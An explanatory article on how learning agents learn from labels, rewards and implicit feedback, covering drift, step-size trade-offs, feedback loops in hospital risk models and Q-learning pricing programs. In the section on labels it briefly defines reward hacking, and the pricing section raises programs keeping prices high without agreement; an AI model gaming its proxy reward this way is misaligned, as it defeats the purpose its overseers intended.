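# How AI agents learn from labels, rewards and implicit feedback, and why their behaviour drifts

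## What a learning agent is, what it learns from, and what drift means

A learning agent is a computer system that observes a situation, chooses an action and changes its later choices according to what follows. Examples include spam filters that adjust to the messages people report, recommendation feeds, ride-matching services and coding assistants. Engineers build systems this way when nobody can write down the right action for every case in advance. Because the system keeps learning, it may behave differently next month than it did when it was tested, and its users may also change, partly in response to it. "Drift" is the usual word for such change, but it covers several different things, and research fields do not agree on its meaning.

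### When a fixed rule is enough

For some tasks a fixed rule is enough. Computer scientists solved checkers in 2007, and *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) cites the resulting program as one that further learning cannot improve. The rules of checkers don't change, and the program can store everything it needs to play perfectly.

Few jobs are like that. A form with thirty yes-or-no questions has more than a billion possible sets of answers, so nobody can write a rule for each, and any shorter rulebook has to group together cases that may need different treatment. Experts often can't supply the rules either, because much professional judgement is like recognising a friend's voice, which most people can do but can't explain. An expert may be able to judge thousands of cases without being able to state the rule behind those judgements.

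Training on examples avoids both problems, but it doesn't solve a third, that a rule can be right when someone writes it and wrong a year later. The programs that beat champions at backgammon and Go learned by playing against themselves. Their makers then stopped updating them for the matches, which was safe because the games do not change.

### The parts of an agent

An agent's environment is everything outside it that supplies its observations or responds to its actions. Its policy assigns a probability to each available action, given a summary of what the agent has observed so far. Its update rule, which Behdin and colleagues call a "learning rule", determines from the history of observations and actions which policy the agent will use from then on.

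The smallest example Behdin and colleagues offer is a neural network with one input, one layer of 32 units and one output, which they describe with 64 adjustable numbers. Every setting of those numbers is a different policy. The update rule changes the numbers after each piece of feedback, and the step size controls how much they change. Engineers often shrink the step size to zero towards the end of training, after which the network still has a policy but no longer learns.

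Whether an agent is learning or following a fixed policy depends partly on what counts as its memory. A language model whose weights never change can still answer differently after a user corrects it in the same conversation. One can call this a fixed policy responding to a new input, or count the conversation as part of the agent's memory and call it learning. Behdin and colleagues allow the second interpretation, but leave open how much an agent can learn this way when its memory has limited length.

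### Labels, rewards and implicit feedback

Suppose a customer-service system can send reply A, B or C, and it sends A. A label for this case might be "B", meaning that B is correct and A and C are not. The label would be the same whichever reply the system had sent. Learning from such recorded answers is called supervised learning.

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards. A reward is a number that scores the action taken, such as 0.3 for reply A. From that number alone, the system can't tell what B would have scored, or even whether 0.3 is good. It can find out only by sending B, and later C, to customers, which sometimes means acting against its own best estimate. Researchers call this exploration, and some customers get worse replies as a result. Rewards can also come late. If ten replies lead to one sale, the system receives a single number at the end, and the update rule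 has to divide the credit among the ten replies.

Implicit feedback is harder to use than labels or rewards. When the customer closes the window, reply A may have solved the problem, or the customer may have given up. Before the system can learn from this, someone has to decide what closing the window means and turn it into a label or a number, and that interpretation could be wrong.

*WildReward* (2026), which trained a scoring model on real chatbot conversations, shows how much work it takes to decide what users' reactions mean. The researchers sorted the reactions into levels of satisfaction. Complaints were unreliable when the chatbot had refused a sensitive request, because users often object to correct refusals. Messages with no obvious verdict could hide approval, since a relevant follow-up question may show interest. The researchers therefore counted an ambiguous message as approval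 if it closely resembled a message with positive feedback within two turns of it, and discarded the other ambiguous messages. About 186,000 examples remained. These choices all seem sensible, but each one affects which answers the model scores as good.

It is unclear how useful the feedback in chatbot logs is for training. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) used two collections of logs and tried to learn from the content of the feedback (for instance, that the user wanted a clarification) as well as from whether it was positive or negative. This helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

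Labels are less reliable than they look, because they too are records that somebody made for some purpose. A hospital's diagnosis code, for example, depends on which tests a doctor ordered. Any signal the engineers pick is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want. A system can score well on the proxy in a way that defeats its purpose, which is called reward hacking.

### Noise and ignorance

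Even an unbiased signal varies, and some of that variation is noise that more data cannot remove. The agent is also uncertain because of what it has not yet learned, and more data would remove that uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019), a standard introduction, uses the established terms: aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise, and epistemic uncertainty from lack of knowledge.

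The outcome of a fair coin toss is pure noise. As *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) points out, no further information about the coin would improve on a forecast of 50%. When a coin's bias is unknown, we are also ignorant of its chance of heads. If the coin is roughly fair, ten tosses give an estimate of that chance with a standard error of about 16 percentage points, and a thousand tosses reduce the error to 1.6, but the next toss remains about as hard to predict as before.

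The line between noise and ignorance is less firm than the coin example suggests. Whether uncertainty is reducible depends on what one counts as knowledge, according to *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023). If a camera measured the coin's spin in mid-air, much of the noise would become ignorance. Specialists also disagree on how to measure ignorance. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) discusses a case like that of a coin known to have either two heads or two tails. Ignorance about such a coin is at its maximum if measured by how much the remaining hypotheses disagree, but close to zero if measured by how many remain.

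The distinction is still useful for an agent because the remedies differ. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) links ambiguity in a request to asking the user what they meant, and not knowing a fact to looking it up or handing the decision to someone else.

Change over time complicates this because old data goes out of date. An agent that has seen a thousand tosses can estimate the coin's bias well, but the estimate is less reliable if somebody may have swapped the coin overnight. A surprising toss could then be noise, which the agent should ignore, or the first sign of a different coin, in which case it should update its estimate. The agent can't tell which from one toss.

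### What can drift

A navigation app predicts journey times and recommends the quickest route. After a new bridge opens, a journey that starts from home at eight takes twenty minutes instead of forty. The same inputs now lead to a different outcome. This is concept drift, a change in P(y | X), the probability of the outcome y given the inputs X.

The mix of inputs can also change by itself, for example if more people start asking for directions at night while each journey takes as long as before. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) uses the usual name for this, virtual drift, and keeps "real drift" for changes in P(y | X). *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) counts both as concept drift, because the joint probability P(X, y) equals P(X) × P(y | X) and changes when either factor does. The narrower usage is better for tracing a fault, because a shift in the inputs alone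 need not make a correct prediction rule wrong. The pace of drift also matters. *Handling Concept Drift for Predictions in Business Process Mining* (2020) gives the examples of a failed sensor, which changes the data at once, and customers' buying preferences, which shift gradually.

Now the app sends thousands of drivers down a quiet street, and the street is no longer quick. This is performative shift, in which predictions change the data. The traffic forecast helped make itself false, but a forecast can also help make itself true. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that judges a borrower risky and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay.

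The usual response is to retrain on the new data. Whether this settles depends on how strongly the prediction affects the result. Suppose the street saves drivers 20 minutes if the app predicts no saving, and half a minute less for every minute it predicts. The app predicts 20 minutes and drivers save 10. After retraining it predicts 10, and they save 15. The next results are 12.5 and 13.75, approaching about 13.3, where the prediction matches the result. If every predicted minute instead reduced the saving by a minute and a half, the same retraining would swing more and more widely and never settle.

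Agreement between forecast and result also doesn't prove that a platform has become better at predicting people, because the platform can reduce its errors by moving people towards what it predicts. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls the first learning and the second steering.

Behavioural drift is a change in the agent. For example, a driver asks for the same journey as before, at the same hour and with the same traffic readings, but the app recommends a different road because an update changed its policy. To find such drift, a tester has to keep the input fixed and compare the agent's answers over time.

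Finally, the goal can change. For example, the company may decide that the app should keep traffic away from schools. Routes past schools that were good recommendations are then bad ones, even though the roads, the drivers and the software haven't changed.

A frozen policy has no behavioural drift, but its performance can still get worse. Behdin and colleagues simulated a pendulum, a rod that an agent has to swing upright and keep there, in which friction at the hinge grows as if it were rusting. One agent kept learning for 250,000 steps. Every 30,000 steps, the researchers saved a copy of its policy and ran the copy without further updates. On a hinge that did not rust, the later copies did as well as the learner. On the rusting hinge, the learner kept the rod up, but the copies failed because they had never learned the stronger pushes that a stiff hinge needs. The simulation is a toy problem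 with the rusting built in, and the researchers concede that tuning the learning rate might narrow the gap. Still, a test for behavioural drift alone would have missed the copies' failure, because their policies had not changed.

### Four sources of change, and a world too big to learn

Statisticians call a process non-stationary when the way it produces data changes over time. Behdin and colleagues list four sources of non-stationarity that a system meets after deployment:

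- The agent's own actions alter what it will face later, as when a recommender changes its users' tastes.
- The environment changes for outside reasons, such as seasons, ageing hardware or new regulations.
- The people responsible for the system change its goal.
- Situations arise that the finite training phase did not contain, including rare disasters that the agent had in effect treated as impossible.

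Unlike the other items, the last one can happen without any change in the world. A city may hold its marathon every spring, but the first one the app encounters is still new to it. Behavioural drift is not on the list because the list covers what an agent has to respond to, and behavioural drift is often a result of how it responds.

The big world hypothesis, which the reinforcement-learning researchers Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton set out in 2024, gives a reason to doubt that novelty runs out after enough training. *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023), the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute's summary of an earlier talk by Javed, states the claim that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, which therefore cannot represent the best policy even with unlimited data. Such an agent has to make do with an approximation that suits its present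 surroundings. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the agent's task as taking in, keeping and discarding the right information.

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) tries to formalize this idea mathematically. It treats the agent as part of its environment, so the environment is always larger, however much the agent grows. It then constructs a setting in which any agent that stops learning falls short of the best it could do. This result depends heavily on the chosen goal. In the experiments, an agent is scored by how much continued learning reduces its prediction error compared with a version that has stopped learning, so stopping is almost certain to lose. The hypothesis remains unproven for settings such as roads or hospitals, and some environments,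 such as checkers, are small. But it is plausible, and Behdin and colleagues base their case for letting deployed systems keep learning on it.

### How fast to follow: a running estimate

If the world does keep moving, an agent needs some speed at which to follow it, and the simplest update rule is enough to show the difficulty. Let the navigation app keep an estimate Q of the minutes that a certain route saves. After each trip it observes the actual saving r, which serves as the reward, and updates:

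Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The term in brackets is the error in the estimate, and the step size α, between 0 and 1, is the share of that error that each update corrects. Q-learning, which many pricing algorithms use, extends this rule to sequences of actions. Policy-gradient methods also have a step size, but they adjust the action probabilities directly.

Suppose the route has long saved 10 minutes on average and Q has reached 10. Then the bridge opens and the average jumps to 20. With α = 0.1, and ignoring noise, Q moves to 11, then 11.9, then 12.71. Each update leaves a fraction 1 − α of the error, so after n updates the remaining error is (1 − α)ⁿ of the jump. Since 0.9²² is just under 0.1, removing 90% of the error takes 22 trips, compared with 230 when α = 0.01.

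A large step size looks better so far, but real trips vary. Let individual savings scatter around their average with variance σ², each trip independent of the others. An update multiplies the variance V already in the estimate by (1 − α)² and adds α²σ² of fresh noise. The two effects balance when

V = (1 − α)²V + α²σ², and therefore V = σ² × α/(2 − α).

More trips do not reduce this noise, because each one adds as much new noise as the update removes. Manufacturing engineers use the same formula in the exponentially weighted moving average chart, a control chart dating from 1959 that flags when a production process has slipped off target. Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* derives the formula and applies it to the diameters of piston rings.

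| Step size α | Trips to remove 90% of the error | Noise in Q, as a share of the reward variance | Standard deviation of Q if that of a single trip is 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 33% | 5.8 minutes |
| 0.1 | 22 | 5.3% | 2.3 minutes |
| 0.01 | 230 | 0.5% | 0.7 minutes |

Lowering α from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts the noise variance to roughly a tenth and makes the app about ten times slower to respond to the bridge. These figures are optimistic because they assume that random variation in one trip is unrelated to that in the next, when trips on the same morning share the same traffic jam. According to a formula in Khodadadian's *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (2026), a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring trips, halving with each further trip, multiplies the noise variance at α = 0.1 by about 2.6.

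The app could take large steps early on and smaller ones later, as an ordinary average does. The average's step size at the nth trip is 1/n, and its noise shrinks toward zero if the world doesn't change. But an app that has averaged 1,000 trips before the bridge opens needs another 9,000 to remove 90% of the resulting error.

The best compromise depends on how fast the target moves. Degris, Javed and colleagues (2024), in *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning*, use a formula that Sutton derived in 1981 for a target that takes a small random step before each observation. If those steps have a standard deviation s times that of the noise, the best step size is

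α = (−s² + √(s⁴ + 4s²)) / 2.

For s = 0.1 this gives about 0.095, and for s = 0.01 just under 0.01. So of the two smaller step sizes in the table, the larger is close to right for a route whose average wanders by about a minute per trip, and the smaller for one whose average wanders by about six seconds. At s = 0 the formula gives zero, so an agent is justified in no longer updating its estimate only if the target never moves.

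An agent seldom knows s. Larger errors may come from noisier trips, which require a smaller step, or from faster change, which requires a larger one. Degris and colleagues tested RMSProp, a widely used training method that shrinks its steps when recent errors have been large, on a target whose speed changed every 50,000 updates. RMSProp wrongly decreased the step size when the target sped up and increased it when the target slowed.

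A more sophisticated method has limited room to improve on a well-tuned constant step size. Khodadadian proves that such a step size has a worst-case error within a constant factor of the best any method can achieve, even one that can use later observations. The result applies to a single quantity with Gaussian noise, over a stated range of target movement. The proof assumes the target's path is fixed in advance, so it does not cover cases where the agent's own actions move the target, as when a quiet street fills up because the app recommended it.

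Now suppose that nothing changes. One route truly saves 12 minutes and another saves 10, single trips vary with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, and the app keeps updating both estimates from independent trips. If the savings follow a bell curve, the worse route has the higher estimate about 27% of the time with α = 0.1, and about 2% of the time with α = 0.01. A driver who asks the same question on different days will therefore sometimes get different answers, even though the roads, the traffic and the goal are the same. This behavioural drift comes entirely from the update rule working as designed, and an agent that can follow change will always have some of it. Setting α to zero would end the drift, but the app would then keep recommending the old road after the bridge opens.

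## Hospital risk models: learning from labels that the model itself changes

Developers fit most hospital risk models to old records, freeze them, and refit them months or years later, whereas the navigation app adjusted its estimate after each trip. Health care still relies mainly on such static models, according to *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022). Refitting is complicated because doctors act on the scores, so the records contain the effects of the previous model as well as the course of the illness.

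### From patient records to an alert

SPARRA (Scottish Patients at Risk of Readmission and Admission) is a score that estimates a patient's chance of an emergency hospital admission within 12 months. Family doctors in Scotland can look it up for most of their patients. Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024), in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, built its fourth version from the records of about 4.8 million people. They chose three dates in 2016 and 2017. For each person and date, inputs such as prescriptions and days since the last emergency admission came mostly from the three years before, and the label came from the year after. This gave nearly 13 million labelled examples, about 9% of them positive.

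If someone died at home without being admitted, a literal label would be "no admission", and the model would learn to treat sudden death as a good outcome. The researchers therefore counted deaths as positives, along with admissions. They accepted that the score might run high for terminally ill people whose doctors plan to care for them at home.

The final score is a weighted combination of predictions from several models built from decision trees, rescaled so that predicted risks match observed frequencies. The researchers tested it on people whose records were not used to fit it.

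Risk scores differ in how quickly and directly they affect care. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) contrasts SPARRA with the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. SPARRA scores come out monthly with no prescribed action, though a doctor may arrange closer follow-up for a high-risk patient. The Epic model recalculates every 15 minutes for people already in hospital and alerts clinicians automatically. In intensive care, clinicians may start treatment before the next score appears.

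### Drift from outside

Some drift would happen even if nobody looked at the scores. Davis and colleagues list changes in clinical practice, patients and information systems as causes, and give an example from their own hospital, Vanderbilt University Medical Center. A model there flags patients at risk of suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt within 30 days. In its first year, staff had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 that number jumped to about 136 because the hospital had begun to apply the model to a much broader group of patients. Within the original group, it was still about 22.

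Labels can also drift while patients stay the same. At a German heart and diabetes centre, recorded delirium became more common as staff made extensive efforts to recognise it. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, suspected that the older records had missed many cases, and excluded records from before 2017.

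Seeing what such changes do to a model requires measuring its discrimination and its calibration separately. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients. Its usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is how well predicted risks match observed rates. In a well-calibrated model, about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% develop the condition. If a software fault halved every score, the AUROC would stay the same because the ranking would not change. But every probability would be wrong, and an alert set to go off above 20% would miss everyone whose score used to lie between 20% and 40%.

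Cabanillas Silva and colleagues followed models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at that centre and at a community hospital, covering more than 370,000 hospital stays. They trained a separate model for each condition and hospital on data from earlier years, then ran it unchanged on records up to 2021. No model's AUROC changed significantly from year to year. Calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis at the community hospital, mostly among the higher predicted risks, and slightly for sepsis at the heart centre. Calibration for kidney injury remained stable at both hospitals.

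The researchers suspect that the labels are the reason. Kidney injury labels came from applying a fixed rule to laboratory values, while delirium and sepsis labels came from the diagnosis codes that staff enter at discharge, and coding habits change. This explanation is plausible but untested. The researchers did rule out dataset size and rarity as the cause, because shrinking the kidney data and making the condition artificially rarer produced no shift.

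Staff would have noticed the increase in alerts first. At the community hospital, the share of stays with a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, though about 1.7% of patients had sepsis in both years. Records had grown longer, with more observations per patient, which probably pushed scores over the threshold. A statistical comparison that weighs correct alerts against false ones found no significant loss of usefulness, but there were roughly ten alerts for every case of sepsis, up from seven. The study replayed old records, so it could not show how staff would have reacted. Several of the researchers work for Dedalus HealthCare, a company with an interest in the models' durability.

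A longer study of a different task found the same split. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, trained a model on 2016 and 2017 arrivals at an Australian emergency department to predict who would need a bed, then tested it on nearly half a million arrivals up to 2023. Without retraining, the average AUROC was 0.875, slightly above its value in training. But the error of the daily bed forecast, calculated by adding up the individual probabilities, grew from almost nothing to an average of 7.4 beds. Retraining every six months cut that to 4.0, and retraining every three months did no better.

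Even the retrained models' bed forecasts worsened over the years. Each retraining used all the earlier data, so recent changes counted for less and less, as in a running average whose step size keeps shrinking.

### Drift that the model causes

The Australian model ran only in simulation, so its forecasts changed nobody's treatment. In a hypothetical hospital, a group of patients has a 40% risk of a bad outcome without treatment and a 20% risk with it. Doctors treat when the predicted risk exceeds 30%, and the hospital retrains the model on each year's records.

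| Year | Predicted risk | What doctors do | Risk in that year's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | treat | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | do not treat | 40% |
| 3 | 40% | treat | 20% |
| 4 | 20% | do not treat | 40% |

Every model here fits its training data perfectly and is wrong by 20 percentage points once in use. With 1,000 such patients a year, the annual number of bad outcomes alternates between 200 and 400. If the hospital had never retrained, there would have been 200 every year, even though the first model would have looked badly miscalibrated throughout. Pooling all past records does not help. If the groups are of equal size, the prediction hovers at or just above 30%, and the treatment still alternates.

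The cycle is so stubborn because no prediction in this example can come true. Any figure above 30% leads to a risk of 20%, and any other figure leads to 40%. Perdomo and colleagues worked out in general when repeated retraining settles down. Write θ for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears while that model is in use. The data are ε-sensitive if, for every pair of models,

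W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖.

The left side is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance by which one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. So ε limits how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. The result also depends on the loss, the penalty for wrong predictions that training minimises. Let γ be the least amount by which the loss curves upwards as the parameters change, and β the fastest rate at which its slope can change when the parameters or the data do. If

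ε < γ/β,

retraining converges to a single stable point, and each round shrinks the remaining distance to at most εβ/γ of what it was. If ε is equal to γ/β or larger, retraining can fail to converge. For a model that predicts one number and pays the squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1: the outcome has to move less than the prediction does. The hospital's threshold breaks it, since the smallest step across 30% moves the risk by 20 points.

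A more gradual response meets the condition. Suppose doctors treat twice the predicted percentage of patients. A score of 40% then leads them to treat 80% of the group, and the recorded risk is 24%. Here ε is 0.4, so retraining settles, as it did for the app's quiet street, and the score ends at 28.6%. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) proved a clinical version of this in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. If higher scores bring more treatment and treatment lowers risk, exactly one score matches the risk recorded after doctors act on it. Retraining may approach that score, overshooting each time, or may end up alternating between two values.

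The stable model in the gradual example predicts a risk of 28.6%, which matches the actual rate. At that prediction, doctors treat only 57% of the patients, and treating all of them would lower the risk to 20%. If the treatment is safe and plentiful, the hospital has settled on a poor policy, and it can't detect this from the model's accuracy.

A stable model does not always have the smallest prediction error. In this example, a model that always predicted 33.3% would trigger more treatment and lower the risk to 26.7%. It would be miscalibrated, but its average squared error would be slightly lower than the stable model's (0.200 against 0.204), because rarer outcomes are easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues proved that under suitable conditions the stable model and the model with the smallest error are close to each other. Their result is about prediction error and does not show whether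 patients do well.

### What one round of retraining can cost

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, estimated the damage by simulation, using records of about 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. They simulated clinicians responding to the models' predictions, varied how often the clinicians followed them and how well the treatment worked, and changed the patients' outcomes accordingly. They then compared the models' specificity, the share of patients without the outcome whom a model doesn't flag, with each model's threshold set so that it still caught 90% of the patients with the outcome.

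- In the first scenario, the hospital used a model that predicts death and then retrained it once on the new records. It lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity.
- In the second, the hospital first used a model for acute kidney injury and later built a new model for death. The new model's specificity was 8% to 15% lower.
- In the third, both models ran at the same time, and each reduced the effective accuracy of the other by 1% to 28%.

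In the retraining scenario, some very ill patients survive because the model prompted treatment, and the records then link their alarming test results with survival. A model trained on those records predicts a lower risk of death from the same results. It then needs a lower threshold to keep catching 90% of deaths, which flags many more people who would have lived anyway.

The second scenario is more awkward for hospitals because the team building the death model may not know that the kidney model affected its data. Preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths, which changes the outcomes the death model learns from.

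The ranges are wide because they depend on assumptions about how often clinicians would follow a model and how well the treatment would work. The researchers concede that these are rarely known in advance, so 39% is not a forecast for any particular hospital. The results are also compatible with the Australian finding that retraining helps, because the drift in that case came from changes in the world that the model had not caused. A real hospital usually has both kinds of drift at once, and they can't be told apart from the records alone.

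### Accurate predictions that harm patients

So far, the model's influence has reduced its accuracy. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) proved that it can also raise its accuracy. In their example, a hospital wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. It reserves the treatment for those with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours, so the policy withdraws it from the patients it was helping.

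In a hypothetical example, suppose half the patients have slow tumours and a 60% chance of surviving six months, with or without radiotherapy. The others have a 40% chance with it and a 20% chance without. When everyone received radiotherapy, overall survival was 50% and the model's AUROC was 0.60. Under the new policy, survival falls to 40%, but the AUROC rises to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates now differ more. A hospital that checked only the AUROC would wrongly conclude that the policy was working well.

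Retraining can lock in such a self-fulfilling prediction. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) imagine a rule that reserves ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure a 9% chance, so they don't get the machine, and they die. The retrained model predicts 0%, and unlike in the alternating example, the prediction stays there. If ECMO improves enough to save such patients, the records won't show it, because these patients never receive it.

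Falling accuracy can also be a sign of success. Suppose a model separates two untreated groups of equal size, one with a 40% risk of a heart attack and the other with a 20% risk. Its AUROC is 0.62. Doctors then treat the high-risk group and lower its risk to 20%. Heart attacks fall by a third, but the AUROC drops to 0.5, no better than guessing. The prediction is self-defeating because it led doctors to prevent some of the heart attacks it predicted. If the hospital withdrew the model for poor performance, those heart attacks would return.

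Checking calibration as well would show that something had changed, but not whether the change was for the better. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model can be calibrated both before and after its introduction only if it changes no treatments, or changes them only where treatment makes no difference. So a model that stays perfectly calibrated in use was useless for treatment decisions. The proofs cover only a simple case, with a single yes-or-no feature and a hospital that used to treat everyone or no one, and the radiotherapy and ECMO cases are hypothetical. But one counterexample is enough to disprove the assumption that accuracy after deployment shows that a model is safe.

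### The remedies and their costs

Vaid and colleagues conclude that hospitals may have to record when a model influenced care. In the alternating example, if the records showed which patients were treated because of the score, analysts could see that 20% is not the untreated risk. Balcarcel and colleagues add that knowing how often clinicians followed a model helps to explain an apparent loss of accuracy. Keeping these records doesn't withhold anything from patients, and mainly requires staff time and a more detailed file on each patient.

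A risk score's influence on treatment is hard to record. A surgeon who sees the score along with a scan and the patient in person may not know how much the score mattered, and Chislett and colleagues point out that most British health services lack the systems to record it. Even good records would not supply the missing outcomes. According to *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022), data from patients who had a score but no treatment are not enough to learn the untreated risk. Doctors had reasons for leaving those patients untreated, so they may well have been healthier in ways the data do not capture.

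A hold-out set supplies the missing outcomes directly. The hospital picks some patients at random, computes no score for them, and retrains the model only on their records. Doctors may still treat these patients on their own judgement. In the alternating example, if nobody is treated without a score and the hospital holds out 100 of the 1,000 patients each year, the model keeps predicting about 40% and doctors treat the other 900. About 220 patients a year then have bad outcomes, compared with an average of 300 under ordinary retraining.

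But 20 of those 220 happen only because the hospital withheld the score. A smaller hold-out set harms fewer people but gives a noisier estimate. With 100 patients, the estimate would fall to 30% or below by chance in about one year in forty, and the other 900 patients would then go untreated.

Clinical trials also withhold treatments from some patients, usually on the grounds that nobody yet knows which group will do better. Chislett and colleagues admit that this defence fails for hold-out sets, because a hospital would not be using the score unless it expected patients to benefit. Asking for volunteers respects patients' choice but yields an unrepresentative sample, which makes the model worse for everyone. Holding out whole hospitals or districts gives patients in one place the same care as their neighbours, but care then differs between places. Chislett and colleagues think a hold-out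 set without consent could be defensible for SPARRA, where the danger is rarely immediate and the score is a small part of the decision. For the sepsis model, they call it a gross violation of research ethics, with or without consent. Hold-out sets are often most needed where they are least acceptable, because a missing score and a wrong score both do most harm when the illness is dangerous.

Causal modelling tries to avoid withholding scores by estimating two risks for each patient instead of one, for example 40% if untreated and 20% if treated. New records of treated patients then update only the estimate for treated patients, and the alternation stops. The estimates are most trustworthy when they come from randomised trials, but some patients in those trials go without the treatment, which raises an ethical problem similar to that of withholding scores.

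Estimates from ordinary records depend on the assumption that the data include whatever influenced both the treatment and the outcome. If doctors treat the patients who look worst at the bedside, and nobody records how they looked, treated patients will die more often and the treatment will seem useless. That mistake harms patients who never agreed to take part in an experiment. If doctors treat everyone with a certain risk profile, estimates of how these patients would fare without treatment have to rely on increasingly old data.

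Van Amsterdam and colleagues favour testing whether a model helps by giving it to some caregivers, chosen at random, and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. This is the right test because it measures health rather than the model's accuracy. But Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such trials can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

A hospital can also decline to retrain. Liley, Bohner and colleagues fitted a test model to Scottish data from 2014 and found no significant loss of performance when they applied it to patients up to 2017. The version of SPARRA then in use had not been updated since 2012. But if patients' untreated risk falls, a frozen model will continue to prompt treatment they no longer need. It also cannot benefit from better methods or new data.

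Scotland faced this problem when it replaced that version, because doctors had been able to act on its scores throughout the years that supplied the new training data. Nobody can tell how much this lowered the recorded risks, because there are no recent Scottish data unaffected by the score for comparison. The researchers proposed showing doctors whichever of the two scores is higher. This protects patients whose risk looks low only because doctors helped them in response to the old score, but it slightly worsens discrimination and calibration. Someone whose risk has truly fallen may also keep the old, higher score.

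## Pricing algorithms: learning from profit and loss against other learners

A pricing program needs no labels because its reward is the profit it earns at the prices it sets. The hospital model's own predictions changed the data, but in a market a competitor's program may be learning too, and each program's prices then change what the other learns. Economists worry that such programs could keep prices high without anyone having agreed to it, while competition law mostly targets explicit agreements. Firms rarely disclose how their pricing software works, so much of the evidence comes from simulated sellers.

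### One table, updated one entry at a time

The usual simulated seller runs Q-learning, which the computer scientist Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989. The navigation app's running estimate tracked a single number, whereas Q-learning keeps a table of them. The table has a row for each state (here, the prices both sellers charged last time) and a column for each price the program could charge next. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total profit from charging price a in state s and choosing the best-looking price ever after, with later profits counting for less. After each period, the program updates one entry:

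Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

- π is the profit the program has just earned.
- s′ is the new state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest entry in its row, which is the program's current estimate of everything it can earn from there on.
- δ, the discount factor, sets how much the future counts. At 0.95, a profit 14 periods away is worth about half as much as the same profit today.
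- α is the learning rate, the same step size as in the app's rule.

Suppose two sellers with a unit cost of 1 both charge 1.78. In the market that most of these studies simulate, each then earns about 0.322 per period. One seller's program cuts its price to 1.62 while the rival stays at 1.78, which raises the first seller's profit to 0.354. The program's table had an entry of 6.20 for this price cut, and the highest entry in the row for the new state is 6.00. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, the bracket is 0.354 + 0.95 × 6.00 − 6.20 = −0.146, so the entry for the price cut falls by 0.022 to 6.178.

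The cut raised today's profit, but the program's estimate of the cut's value fell because the cut led to a state with a low value. That state's value may be low because the rival has usually responded to such cuts with cuts of its own. The program does not represent a rival or retaliation, so the rival's past reactions affect its estimate only through the 6.00.

To explore prices other than the one with the highest entry, the program charges a random price with probability ε = e^(−βt) in period t. If β is 4 in a million, this probability is still 67% after 100,000 periods but falls to about 2% after a million.

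### Why a learning rival breaks the guarantee

Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that Q-learning converges to the best policy under certain conditions. The program has to keep trying every action in every state, and the same action in the same state must always have the same chances of each result.

A learning rival violates the second condition. The estimate of 6.00 in the example reflects how the rival used to react. If the rival's table has changed since then, the same price cut now has different consequences, and the estimate averages over policies that the rival no longer follows. Each seller's random experiments also add noise to what the other observes. The programs may still settle, perhaps even on good policies, but no general theorem guarantees this, so researchers have to run the simulation to find out.

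### The 2020 experiment

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had pricing programs learn from profit while competing as two sellers of similar but not identical products. In a market that lasts one round, both sellers charge about 1.47 if each picks its best price given the other's. This competitive price is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither seller can gain by changing only its own price. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge about 1.92. The programs could choose among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. They remembered only the last period's prices, which makes 225 states and 3,375 table entries.

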